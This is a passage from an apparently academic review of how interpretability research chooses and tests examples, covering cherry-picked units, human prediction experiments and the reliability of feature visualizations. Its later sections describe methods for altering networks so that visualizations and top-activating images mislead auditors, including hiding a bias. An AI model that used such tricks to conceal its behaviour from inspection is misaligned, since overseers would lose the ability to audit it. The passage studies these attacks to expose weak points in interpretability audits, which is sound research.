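None of these formulas corrects for a non-random sample. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examined whether language models that explain an agent's actions will rationalize wrong ones, and cites a rate of 16 out of 20, which has a Wilson interval of 58% to 92%. But the researchers' logs don't record how they selected the 20 cases in enough detail to rule out cherry-picking, and the paper acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of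 the explainer from the effect of the sample. The true rate for ordinary cases could therefore lie well outside the interval.

### What a hand-picked example can prove

One good example is enough to prove that something exists. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 show that a network can learn to detect curves, and it doesn't matter how long researchers searched for them. One example can also refute a universal claim. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which disproves the claim that every unit in the network has a single meaning.

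Hand-picked examples can't show how common something is, because the researcher decided how many to include. They can't show how important it is either, since a striking unit may contribute little to the network's output. Hand-picked units can still be representative, but checking this requires comparing them with randomly chosen ones. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* and found that people predicted what activated the units about equally well in both groups.

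In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for interpreting the insides of networks, Räuker and colleagues (2022) call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They accept that successful cases are useful as illustrations but object to judging a method by them. Doing so can lead researchers to overestimate what the method can do, and can lead the field to favour methods that explain only simple parts of a network. For instance, a method that assigns each feature to one unit can produce excellent examples and still be useless for features spread over many units.

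They recommend testing methods on tasks chosen either at random or adversarially, which means deliberately picking cases where the method is likely to fail. Adversarially chosen examples are also hand-picked, but the selection works against the claim. If a critic picks the ten units most likely to be unclear and all ten turn out to be clear, that is stronger evidence than ten clear units from a random sample. But any failures the critic finds don't show how often the method fails.

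### Showing more units and more of the range

Random samples of units are easy to draw, but some of the units will be dull or impossible to interpret, and a sample of 30 will probably miss a type of unit that makes up 1% of the layer.

Releasing examples for every unit, as *Feature Visualization* did for its network, removes the choice of units and lets readers draw their own samples, but the researchers still chose the dataset and the settings. For the largest sparse autoencoders, it also produces more material than anyone could realistically read. At ten seconds per feature, looking through a million features would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

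To understand a unit better, researchers need examples from its whole activation range. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced an automatic way of labelling units, tried this on some of its most interpretable units. The labels fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations well, but images from the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different things. Labels for colours held up better than labels for objects. The fit worsens partly because some categories have too few images to fill the wider ranges. If a dataset of 50,000 images includes 50 beagles, even a perfect beagle detector must have at least 450 other pictures in its top 1%. Researchers should therefore report the activations along with the images, so that readers can tell a moderate response from one close to zero.

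Examples with moderate activations can also reveal faults that are not visible in those with the strongest. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model with a known bias that appeared in images from the middle of the activation range but not in those with the highest activations. For language models, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) prints texts from the lower boundary, the mean and the upper boundary of a neuron's activations. The drawback is that people have more examples to judge, and many of the weaker ones will be ambiguous.

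### Several visualizations for one unit

Because different random starts often lead to similar images, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune looked for a way to show the different kinds of image, or facets, that activate the same unit. The grocery-store unit in a version of AlexNet, for example, has to recognise rows of fruit as well as a shopfront seen from the car park. Their method, multifaceted feature visualization, works as follows:

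1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training images of grocery stores and record the activations of the network's seventh layer for each, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers and then to two, so that every image becomes a point on a flat map and similar images lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run the usual optimization ten times, starting from each of these averages instead of from noise.

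The results included separate images of produce, a checkout and the front of a store. Units inside the network have no labelled class, so for each one Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 validation images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. Using the top 2% is a big improvement on using the top nine images. In the invented example, the top 2% would include 100 dogs and 100 cars, so a cluster of cars should appear. But it would still miss a second kind of input that activated the unit too weakly to be in the top 2%.

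The method requires researchers to decide how many facets a unit has. Nguyen and colleagues chose ten and called finding the true number an open question. A facet can also disappear during optimization. When optimization started from stuffed peppers, it produced a whole pepper. For one hidden unit, starting from a photocopier and starting from a truck both produced something like a yellow dog. The pepper result could mean that the unit doesn't respond to the stuffing, or just that optimization moved toward a more common kind of pepper. Other ways of producing varied images have similar difficulties. In a later survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask how different two images should be, and by what measure.

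A more recent method, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), clusters real image patches that strongly activate a neuron and proposes concepts for each cluster. This avoids the problems of optimization, but it also starts from strong activations.

### Weak, negative and missing responses

Top examples show what activates a unit, but a label such as "crosswalk" also implies that pictures without crosswalks should not activate it. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measured how often such pictures do. Among pictures from Google without a crosswalk, 28% activated the crosswalk unit to some degree, but only 0.5% passed a 60% activation threshold. For the label "central reservation" (the strip that divides a road), the figures were 85% and 2.9%. Both labels describe strong activations reasonably well but weak ones poorly, so a researcher who uses them should also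 state the threshold.

Some units respond to the absence of something, which top images can't reveal. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence, meaning that adding a concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. A network can do this by giving a unit a positive weight from one detector and a negative weight from another. For example, a setter's features might raise an Irish setter unit's activation, while the snout of another breed lowers it. That snout won't appear in the unit's top images or in an ordinary feature visualization, because it would reduce the activation.

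Hesse and colleagues suggest running the optimization in reverse to find the image that lowers the unit's value most. They use the value before negative totals become zero, because afterwards a strongly suppressed unit looks the same as one the image doesn't affect. They tested this on a small network they built by hand, with one output that responds to rightward motion and is suppressed by leftward motion. Minimization revealed the suppression, which top-activating examples did not show. The approach doubles the number of images to produce and interpret, and the images it produces are as extreme as those from ordinary feature visualization.

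The opposite failure occurs when a unit or feature doesn't activate on something it should respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored as highly interpretable, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were similar, they had people rate some of them without knowing where each came from. The raters judged 79% of the texts that had not activated the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples.

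Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, although 82 is only 6% of the total. The result also covers only about a fifth of the features they sampled. They drew 10,000 features at random from the dictionary, then excluded those that were too rare or that failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061. They report this filter and acknowledge that it may favour simpler features.

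### How papers report their selection

There seems to be no count of how often interpretability papers explain how they chose their examples. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) comes closest. It reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining machine learning models. A third evaluated the method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing, though that share fell over time. Nauta and colleagues describe such examples as potentially cherry-picked, but they didn't record how many papers gave a selection rule, and anecdotal examples may also be chosen at random.

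Estimates of how often explainability papers test their explanations on people also depend on which papers are counted. Nauta and colleagues found that 22% of papers presenting new methods at leading conferences did so. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), which covers a much broader literature, puts the figure at 0.7%.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that many findings about mechanisms in networks still come from small sets of examples, and suggests that statisticians could help with screening thousands of neurons. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform for critiques, replications and negative results that don't fit into papers. Such a platform would help with discarded runs, which a reader can't detect from a finished figure, but researchers would have to spend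 time writing up their failures.

Researchers can state a selection rule in only a sentence or two. For example, they might write that they drew 30 units from a layer with a random number generator, and that they show nine random images from each fifth of every unit's activation range. They can still choose a rule after seeing which one gives the best figure, unless they preregister it.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's 2016 paper is a good early example of candour about how images were chosen. In the caption to their figure of units from all eight layers, they describe the images as hand-picked. For a comparison with older methods, they used the categories that earlier papers had illustrated. This choice would have favoured the older methods if the earlier researchers had published their best images.

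A clearly stated rule for choosing examples can still limit what an experiment shows. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked features by their average activation on the 50 image patches that activated each one most, and kept the top 100 for inspection. Its ablation experiments used eight visually interpretable features covering different parts of an aircraft, such as landing gear and cockpits, and tested each feature only on its top 50 patches. The experiments can therefore show whether these eight features affect predictions where they are strongly active, but not whether a typical feature does, or whether these eight matter on ordinary images.

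*Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) concerns decoding what people see from recordings of their brain activity. The researchers used only training images to choose six neurons for each part of their model and the concepts to associate with them. They then showed the five test images with the highest activations. If a concept had fitted a neuron only by luck in the training images, the test images would probably not match it. But because only the top five are shown, they can't confirm that the concept fits the neuron's weaker responses.

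## Do highly activating images help people predict what a unit does?

If a set of images explains what a unit responds to, people who have studied the images should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new one. This is a better test than asking whether the images look clear, because the prediction can fail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as the improvement it makes to such predictions:

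$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

The second term matters because people often guess correctly with no explanation at all.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues appear to have been the first to measure how well people predict the activations of units inside an image classifier. Each trial used one unit, a channel of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it least, and had to pick which of two new photographs activates it more. Psychologists call this task a two-alternative forced choice, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

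The images at the sides, called reference images, were either photographs from ImageNet or feature visualizations. The researchers made the weakly activating visualizations by running the optimization in reverse. The first experiment tested ten participants, all familiar with networks of this kind, on 45 units. The second tested 23 participants on 80 units and varied how many reference images people saw and whether these included weakly activating ones.

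| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second experiment: one strong | 73% | 64% |

With no reference images, participants in the first experiment scored close to 50%. So the feature visualizations helped, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, helped more. People were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. The thirteen participants in the second experiment who had no relevant expertise did about as well as the experts.

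The photographs had an obvious advantage because the two test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues fairly reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. The feature visualizations also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Stopping the optimization early removed that difference, but the resulting images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

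The score for feature visualizations fell by ten points between the two experiments, while the score for photographs barely changed. The second experiment used different units and included lay participants, and either change might explain the fall. The 82% figure that people tend to quote looks like the high end of what the method achieves.

### Hand-picked and random units

The first experiment also directly tested whether people do better on hand-picked units than on randomly chosen ones. Borowski and colleagues drew 36 of the 45 units at random and picked the other nine for interpretability, mostly from units that *Feature Visualization* had highlighted. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant with either feature visualizations (p = .18) or photographs (p = .59). Borowski and colleagues concluded that hand-picking was a minor concern.

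The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Ten people judged nine hand-picked units, which gave only 90 answers for each type of reference image. If every answer were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be roughly nine percentage points for feature visualizations, so a true advantage of nine points would have had only about a 50% chance of reaching significance. With photographs, the average score was 92%, so the hand-picked units had little room to do better.

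A further analysis in the paper's appendix pooled both types of reference image and did find a significant advantage for hand-picked units (p = .035). The hand-picked units also all came from one kind of branch in the network, so they differed from most of the random ones in more than their clarity.

The test images were also extreme. Out of 50,000 photographs, the correct answer always came from roughly the 110 that activate the unit most, and the wrong answer from the 20 that activate it least. Clear and unclear units may look alike on a task this easy. To show that hand-picking makes no difference, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference they would ignore and collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

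### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualization claim that it isolates what causes a unit to activate, whereas photographs may not show whether the unit responds to a dog's eye or its whole face. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that if this is true, people who have seen feature visualizations should be better at predicting how a unit's activation changes when part of a photograph is hidden.

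The researchers started with a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering about a sixth of the picture. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. Fifty online workers took part in each of five conditions, which covered 18 units of InceptionV1. The researchers also calculated how well someone would do by following a simple rule that ignores the unit.

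| Reference images or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or mixed with feature visualizations | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| Rule: choose the copy that shows more of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square hides the less varied area | 63% |

Feature visualizations had a utility of about seven points and were no better than photographs. Someone who kept the main object in view would have gained three of those seven points without knowing anything about the unit. Carelessness among participants can't explain the result, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher.

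This is good evidence against a large advantage for feature visualizations, but a square of that size will often hide a dog's eye and much of its face together. The experiment then can't detect whether people know which of the two the unit responds to, which is the distinction that feature visualizations are supposed to reveal. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed shape and size limit the test's precision. They also found that people did better when the two copies differed more in activation.

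### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

The units of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), a network from 2014, might have been unusually hard or easy to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the forced-choice task with 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses from online workers, and 76,000 passed their quality checks. Before starting, they decided that a difference of ten percentage points between networks would matter in practice and calculated how many units they needed to detect it. Borowski and colleagues had not planned their comparison of hand-picked and random units this way.

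The nine networks had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. Neither the size of the network nor the size of its training set made a practical difference. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine. They did slightly worse with the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than with InceptionV1. Photographs also helped people more than feature visualizations did in all seven networks where the researchers tried both. One of the seven had been trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. This improved its feature visualizations, as many researchers had expected, but photographs were still far more helpful.

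All these scores come from the easiest version of the task. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images, the researchers also tried test photographs with less extreme activations while keeping the same reference images:

| Difficulty | Where the test photographs came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The ends of the activation range | Well above chance with photographs, lower with feature visualizations |
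| Medium | 99th percentile | Sharp drop with photographs; close to 50% with feature visualizations |
| Hard | 95th percentile | Lower again with photographs |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | Lower still with photographs |

The medium condition is still very favourable. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of the training images do, although more than 12,000 images activate it more strongly. Yet this small change made feature visualizations nearly useless. The units that people found easiest at the extremes also weren't reliably the ones they still predicted best in the medium condition, so the easy task can't identify units that people understand more generally.

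Some drop is unavoidable, because photographs with closer activations probably differ less in whatever the unit detects. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair. If a unit responded to one kind of picture at the top of its range and another kind lower down, the reference images would not help people judge the test images. They argue against this by showing that activations have a single smooth peak. But the 15 units they plot come from InceptionV1, not from the two networks in the experiment, and two overlapping groups can also produce a single smooth peak. The neuron in ResNet-50 that prefers snow also responds more weakly to dog-like animals, so the concern is plausible. Whether people misunderstood the units or the units respond to different things at different strengths, the strongest images are a poor guide to the rest of the range.

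### A program in place of the participants

Human experiments are too expensive to cover whole networks. Testing every unit in InceptionV1 would cost around $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, an existing tool that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two test photographs, the program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Its probability of choosing correctly is

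$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_+$ is the result for the photograph that activates the unit more, and $\Delta_-$ is the result for the other. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly $p$ moves away from 0.5 as the difference between the two results grows. If the two photographs resemble the references equally, $p$ is 0.5. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

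Across the units in the 2023 experiment, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Each unit's human accuracy is based on only about 30 answers, so even a perfect score would have had a correlation of about 0.82. The researchers set $\alpha$ using 5% of these units, so they had little opportunity to tailor the program to the data.

They then predicted people's accuracy on units that nobody had tested. In InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring units had an average score of 0.99 in both networks, and the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in InceptionV1 and 0.59 in ResNet-50. When 236 new participants did the task, their accuracy was close to these scores, and their accuracy on randomly chosen units fell in between.

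This is much stronger evidence about selection than the comparison of nine hand-picked units with 36 random ones. The same network contains units that people predict almost perfectly and units on which they do little better than chance, so a researcher who showed only the first kind could badly mislead readers. Researchers who pick units by eye may not separate the two kinds as well as the program does, which might be why the earlier difference was so small.

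Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. This is a slight problem for the field, because many of its best-known examples, including the curve detectors, come from InceptionV1. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.59. The same pattern appeared during the training of a single network, ResNet-50. Its average peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that simple detectors, such as those for colour, form first and are later replaced by more complex ones.

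The program does all this by comparing how images look, without any hypothesis about what a unit detects. Its success shows that someone could score highly on the forced-choice task by matching appearances, without being able to say what the unit responds to, though it doesn't prove that people use this strategy. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

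### Correct answers by elimination

Participants can also succeed by ruling out the wrong photograph. If one test photograph clearly resembles the weakly activating references, the other must be the answer. Several participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments said that these references had been important to their decisions.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000), which carry little or no information about what activates the unit. Participants should have scored 50% if they relied on understanding what activates the unit, but they scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

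The usual baseline of 50% is therefore too low, and by a different amount for each network. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. ResNet-50 scored about 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 about 27 points above its own, which reverses their order. But the margin of error on the difference between the two baselines is about three points, and the original scores add more uncertainty. The control is convincing as a criticism of the task, but I would not use it to rank the two networks.

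Elimination can also be a legitimate strategy, since knowing what a unit does not respond to is part of understanding it. And it can't explain all of Borowski and colleagues' results. Participants who saw a single strongly activating image had no weakly activating ones to use for elimination, but they still scored 73% with photographs and 64% with feature visualizations.

### Pointing and naming

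Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong photograph. In both, participants studied a feature visualization, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature responds in each. In the first task, they clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the second, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, on features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from six vision transformers.

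On the pointing task, a score of 50 means a click landed where the feature's response was average. The best network, a transformer trained on labelled photographs, scored 86. Four newer general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Descriptions of their features also matched the images less well, and people agreed less about what those features were.

Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's ability and its interpretability are largely unrelated, because none of their correlations between the two was significant. This is the same mistake as treating p = .18 as proof that hand-picking is harmless. With only six networks, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.8 in magnitude to reach significance. Their correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, very close to the −0.59 found with the automated score across 835 networks. One study measured features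 and the other measured units, but their results seem to agree more than they conflict.

The confidence ratings given with the descriptions were a poor guide to accuracy. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the pointing task. This is a problem for studies that measure only how clear an image looks. In 2026, for example, Zhou and colleagues asked four people and two AI models to rate images of 100 randomly chosen features, without telling them which of three methods had produced each set. A method called EnergyDPS received the highest ratings, but the ratings don't measure whether its images help anyone predict what a feature does. A feature visualization that someone had manipulated to show something clear but irrelevant could also be rated highly, though predictions based on it would probably fail.

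In the pointing task, participants already know that the feature is somewhere in the photograph, so they never have to decide whether it is there. In the forced choice, one of the two photographs is always correct. Neither task measures how often people would expect the unit to respond to an ordinary photograph when it doesn't, which matters if someone wants to use a label such as "dog detector" on new images.

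An accurate prediction of a unit's activation also does not show that the network uses the unit. Colin and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the three features that seemed most important to the network's answer for each of 559 photographs. But they estimated importance from gradients and did not remove the features to see whether the answers changed.

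## Can a feature visualization look clear and still mislead?

Even if a unit's feature visualization clearly shows a feather, the visualization alone can't guarantee that the unit responds to feathers in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They also altered networks so that visualizations would mislead in this way, and looked for signs of the same problem in an ordinary network.

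### Networks altered to show the wrong picture

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant data. They exploited a difference between synthetic images and photographs. Optimization starts from random noise and never produces an image much like a photograph, so a network can process the two kinds of image along separate paths.

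Geirhos and colleagues built two paths into InceptionV1, one for photographs and one for synthetic images, with a small detector that told the two apart with 99.5% accuracy. In such a network, a unit can still respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization shows a donut. They shuffled the visualizations of the whole last layer, and even made units show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the detector occasionally misclassified a photograph as synthetic.

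Their second method works without a detector. Feature visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so an added component can stay inactive for photographs and dominate the unit's output only at extreme activations. Adding such components to ResNet-50 gave all 512 units of a hidden layer nearly the same visualization. The network's accuracy didn't change, and its predictions were identical on 5,878 photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories.

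The donut is a correct result of the optimization, because it does activate the altered unit. *Curve Detectors* argued that feature visualization establishes a causal link, since "running it in reverse" produces a curve. That link holds for the synthetic image, but photographs may activate the unit for a different reason. The case for the curve detectors is strong because it also included drawn curves and labelled photographs.

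These manipulations matter most for audits, where a company might want to hide what its network does from a regulator who relies on feature visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues concede that a known trick is easy to detect, and *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) notes that anyone who inspects the architecture can see the added parts. Its method instead changes the visualizations by training the network further, which adds no conspicuous parts.

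### A check on an ordinary network

Most networks have no hidden detector, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared its activations for visualizations and photographs, layer by layer, to see whether it processes the two differently. Similar sanity checks had already found problems with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's decision.

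They visualized units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category. A good visualization of "airplane" should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of airplanes, such as any that respond to wings. For each pair of images, they ranked each image's activations in a layer by size and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they sampled ten categories at random and made ten visualizations for each.

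The raw correlations are hard to interpret, because even unrelated photographs have something in common and no two photographs of airplanes are processed identically. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled them:

$$s = \frac{r_{vis} - r_{diff}}{r_{same} - r_{diff}}$$

Here $r_{vis}$ is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same category. The two baselines are average correlations between photographs, with $r_{same}$ comparing photographs within a category and $r_{diff}$ comparing photographs from different categories. A score of 1 means that a visualization of an airplane resembles airplane photographs as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. If $r_{same}$ were 0.4 and $r_{diff}$ were 0.2, an $r_{vis}$ of 0.25 would give a score of 0.25.

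The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some convergence there is unsurprising, since the optimization targeted a high activation in the last layer.

Any unusual image might score low. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs, one with none of ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same category in these collections still resembled one another much more than the visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. But this test compares unusual photographs with each other. A more direct control would compare sketches of dogs with photographs of dogs. If sketches also scored near 0, a low score would be weaker evidence against the visualizations, because a sketch can still show what a dog looks like.

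The check may also penalize visualizations for their layout. The largest layer contributes 802,816 numbers to each comparison, one for each of 64 channels at each of 112 by 112 positions, so the correlation depends on where channels are active as well as which ones. A visualization that repeats a dog's face all over the image could activate the right channels in the wrong places. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much this matters.

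Geirhos and colleagues conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images", which is too broad a claim to base on one visualization method and the output units of one network. The check doesn't show that visualizations of hidden units, such as the curve detectors, have the same problem. Still, anyone who presents an output unit's visualization as typical of what InceptionV1 classifies as "airplane" has to explain why the network's middle layers respond to it so differently than to photos of airplanes.

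A good score would not prove that a visualization is right, either. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass the check, and a researcher might then wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### Different functions with the same extremes

A unit's activation is a function of the input image, and feature visualization looks for one image where the activation is highest and one where it is lowest. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, in general, these two images and their activations don't determine how the unit responds to any other image.

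Suppose a unit's input were a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, and compare two possible units:

$$f(x) = x \qquad g(x) = x^{20}$$

Both units have their minimum output, 0, at $x = 0$ and their maximum, 1, at $x = 1$, so their visualizations would be identical. But at $x = 0.8$ the first unit outputs 0.8 and the second about 0.01. The first is above half its maximum for half of all inputs, and the second for only the top 3.4%.

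Someone who knows only the extremes can always guess the value halfway between them and never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no way of reading the visualizations guarantees a smaller error, because for any rule a person uses, some function with the same extremes will make the prediction wrong by at least half the range for some input. The visualizations can't even guarantee that a person will correctly predict whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

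Knowing that the function is a neural network, or that it never falls as its inputs rise, doesn't help. Knowing that it is convex, meaning its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, might reduce the guaranteed error, but at best to a quarter of the range. The functions $x$ and $x^{20}$ are both rising and convex, so neither property would distinguish them.

The result does not apply at all to constants or to straight lines with a single input, because two points determine a straight line. A tight enough limit on how steeply the function can change also helps. If we knew that the unit's output never changed faster than its input, we could rule out $x^{20}$, whose slope reaches 20, and only $x$ would fit.

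An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the exception for single inputs is no use for image classifiers. With just two inputs, $p$ and $q$, even simple weighted sums can be confused:

$$f = 0.9p + 0.1(1-q) \qquad g = 0.1p + 0.9(1-q)$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are lowest when $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, and highest when $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. But when both inputs are 1, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularization could help with functions like these. If the search fixed the overall size of the input, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best input for each function would be proportional to its weights, so the two visualizations would differ.

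The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't show that visualizations mislead people about typical units. Under the theorem, a prediction fails if it is badly wrong for a single possible input, and most possible images are meaningless static. The theorem is also compatible with the finding that people who look at visualizations predict activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how often training produces them.

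A thousand random photographs wouldn't determine the function either, but unlike the extremes, they would show roughly how often a prediction fails on similar photographs.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1. They measured how much the direction of optimization turned from one step to the next and compared this with people's accuracy in the forced-choice task. People were more accurate on units with straighter paths (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy), but mainly when the analysis covered only the first few of 512 steps. A second measure of straightness showed no relationship with accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it would be more persuasive if they had chosen the measure and the number of steps beforehand.

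### The grey square

The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár made a related point soon after *Feature Visualization* appeared, in a post called *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*. Huszár wrote that if a neuron responded perfectly to images of random noise, the image that activates it most might be a plain grey square.

This could happen if a unit's activation tracked the probability density of an image under the noise distribution. Let $x_i$ be the difference between pixel $i$ and medium grey, measured in standard deviations. Apart from a constant, the unit would then compute

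$$a(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i^2$$

The unit's maximum score is 0, reached when every pixel is exactly grey. A typical noise image with 10,000 pixels scores about −5,000. Random noise practically never comes close to plain grey, for the same reason that points drawn from a high-dimensional normal distribution lie in a thin shell far from its centre. Optimization would find the true maximum, a plain grey image that looks like none of the images the unit is supposed to detect.

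Not every noise detector would behave like this. If a network had to distinguish noise from blank images, a useful unit would have to respond less to plain grey than to noise. Huszár's example shows that the most activating image can be unrepresentative, but it doesn't show that this is usually the case.

Huszár concluded that when a visualization looks unlike the photographs that activate a unit, the difference alone doesn't show that the photographs misled researchers about what the unit detects, because an extreme case often looks unlike ordinary ones.

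### Comparing visualizations with photographs

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualizations useful, but recommend them for exploratory rather than confirmatory work, and always in combination with other methods, including dataset examples. This is sensible advice, since a misleading visualization does limited harm if it only suggests a hypothesis that researchers then test. Dataset examples would also expose the altered feather unit, because its top-activating photographs would show feathers while its visualization showed a donut.

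But top-activating examples can be manipulated too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) trained AlexNet further to change which photographs most activate its units while keeping its answers the same. In one experiment, they suppressed the ten photographs that most activated each channel in the fifth convolutional layer. Other photographs, often of different things, replaced them, and the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another experiment, they made photographs of goldfish the top-activating examples for many channels at once.

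Unlike in the donut example, Nanfack and colleagues changed how the units respond to photographs, so the new top-activating examples accurately show what activates the units most. But they are a poor summary of the units' other responses. After the goldfish experiment, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a channel's old and new orderings of photographs was 0.65. Ignoring ties, about 83% of pairs of photographs stayed in the same order on average. A researcher who looked only at the top examples would see goldfish and miss how little the rest of the ordering had changed.

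Nanfack and colleagues also tried to hide bias. They chose 200 AlexNet units with descriptions related to people, and trained the network to make their activations more similar for photographs of men and women. The top-activating examples became more balanced, but the network's answers remained about as biased as before. The training had not explicitly required the answers to stay that way.

The synthetic visualizations hardly changed in the experiments on the fifth layer. One still suggested cats when most of the unit's top-activating photographs showed goldfish. Comparing the two kinds of example would expose this manipulation as well as the donut. It might not expose a manipulation of both, and Geirhos and colleagues say their second method could easily be adapted to top-activating photographs. A mismatch also doesn't prove tampering, because Huszár's noise detector would produce one in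 a network that nobody had manipulated.

### Newer visualization methods

Geirhos and colleagues want anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run their check on it. Recent methods make visualizations look more natural, but their developers have mostly measured other things.

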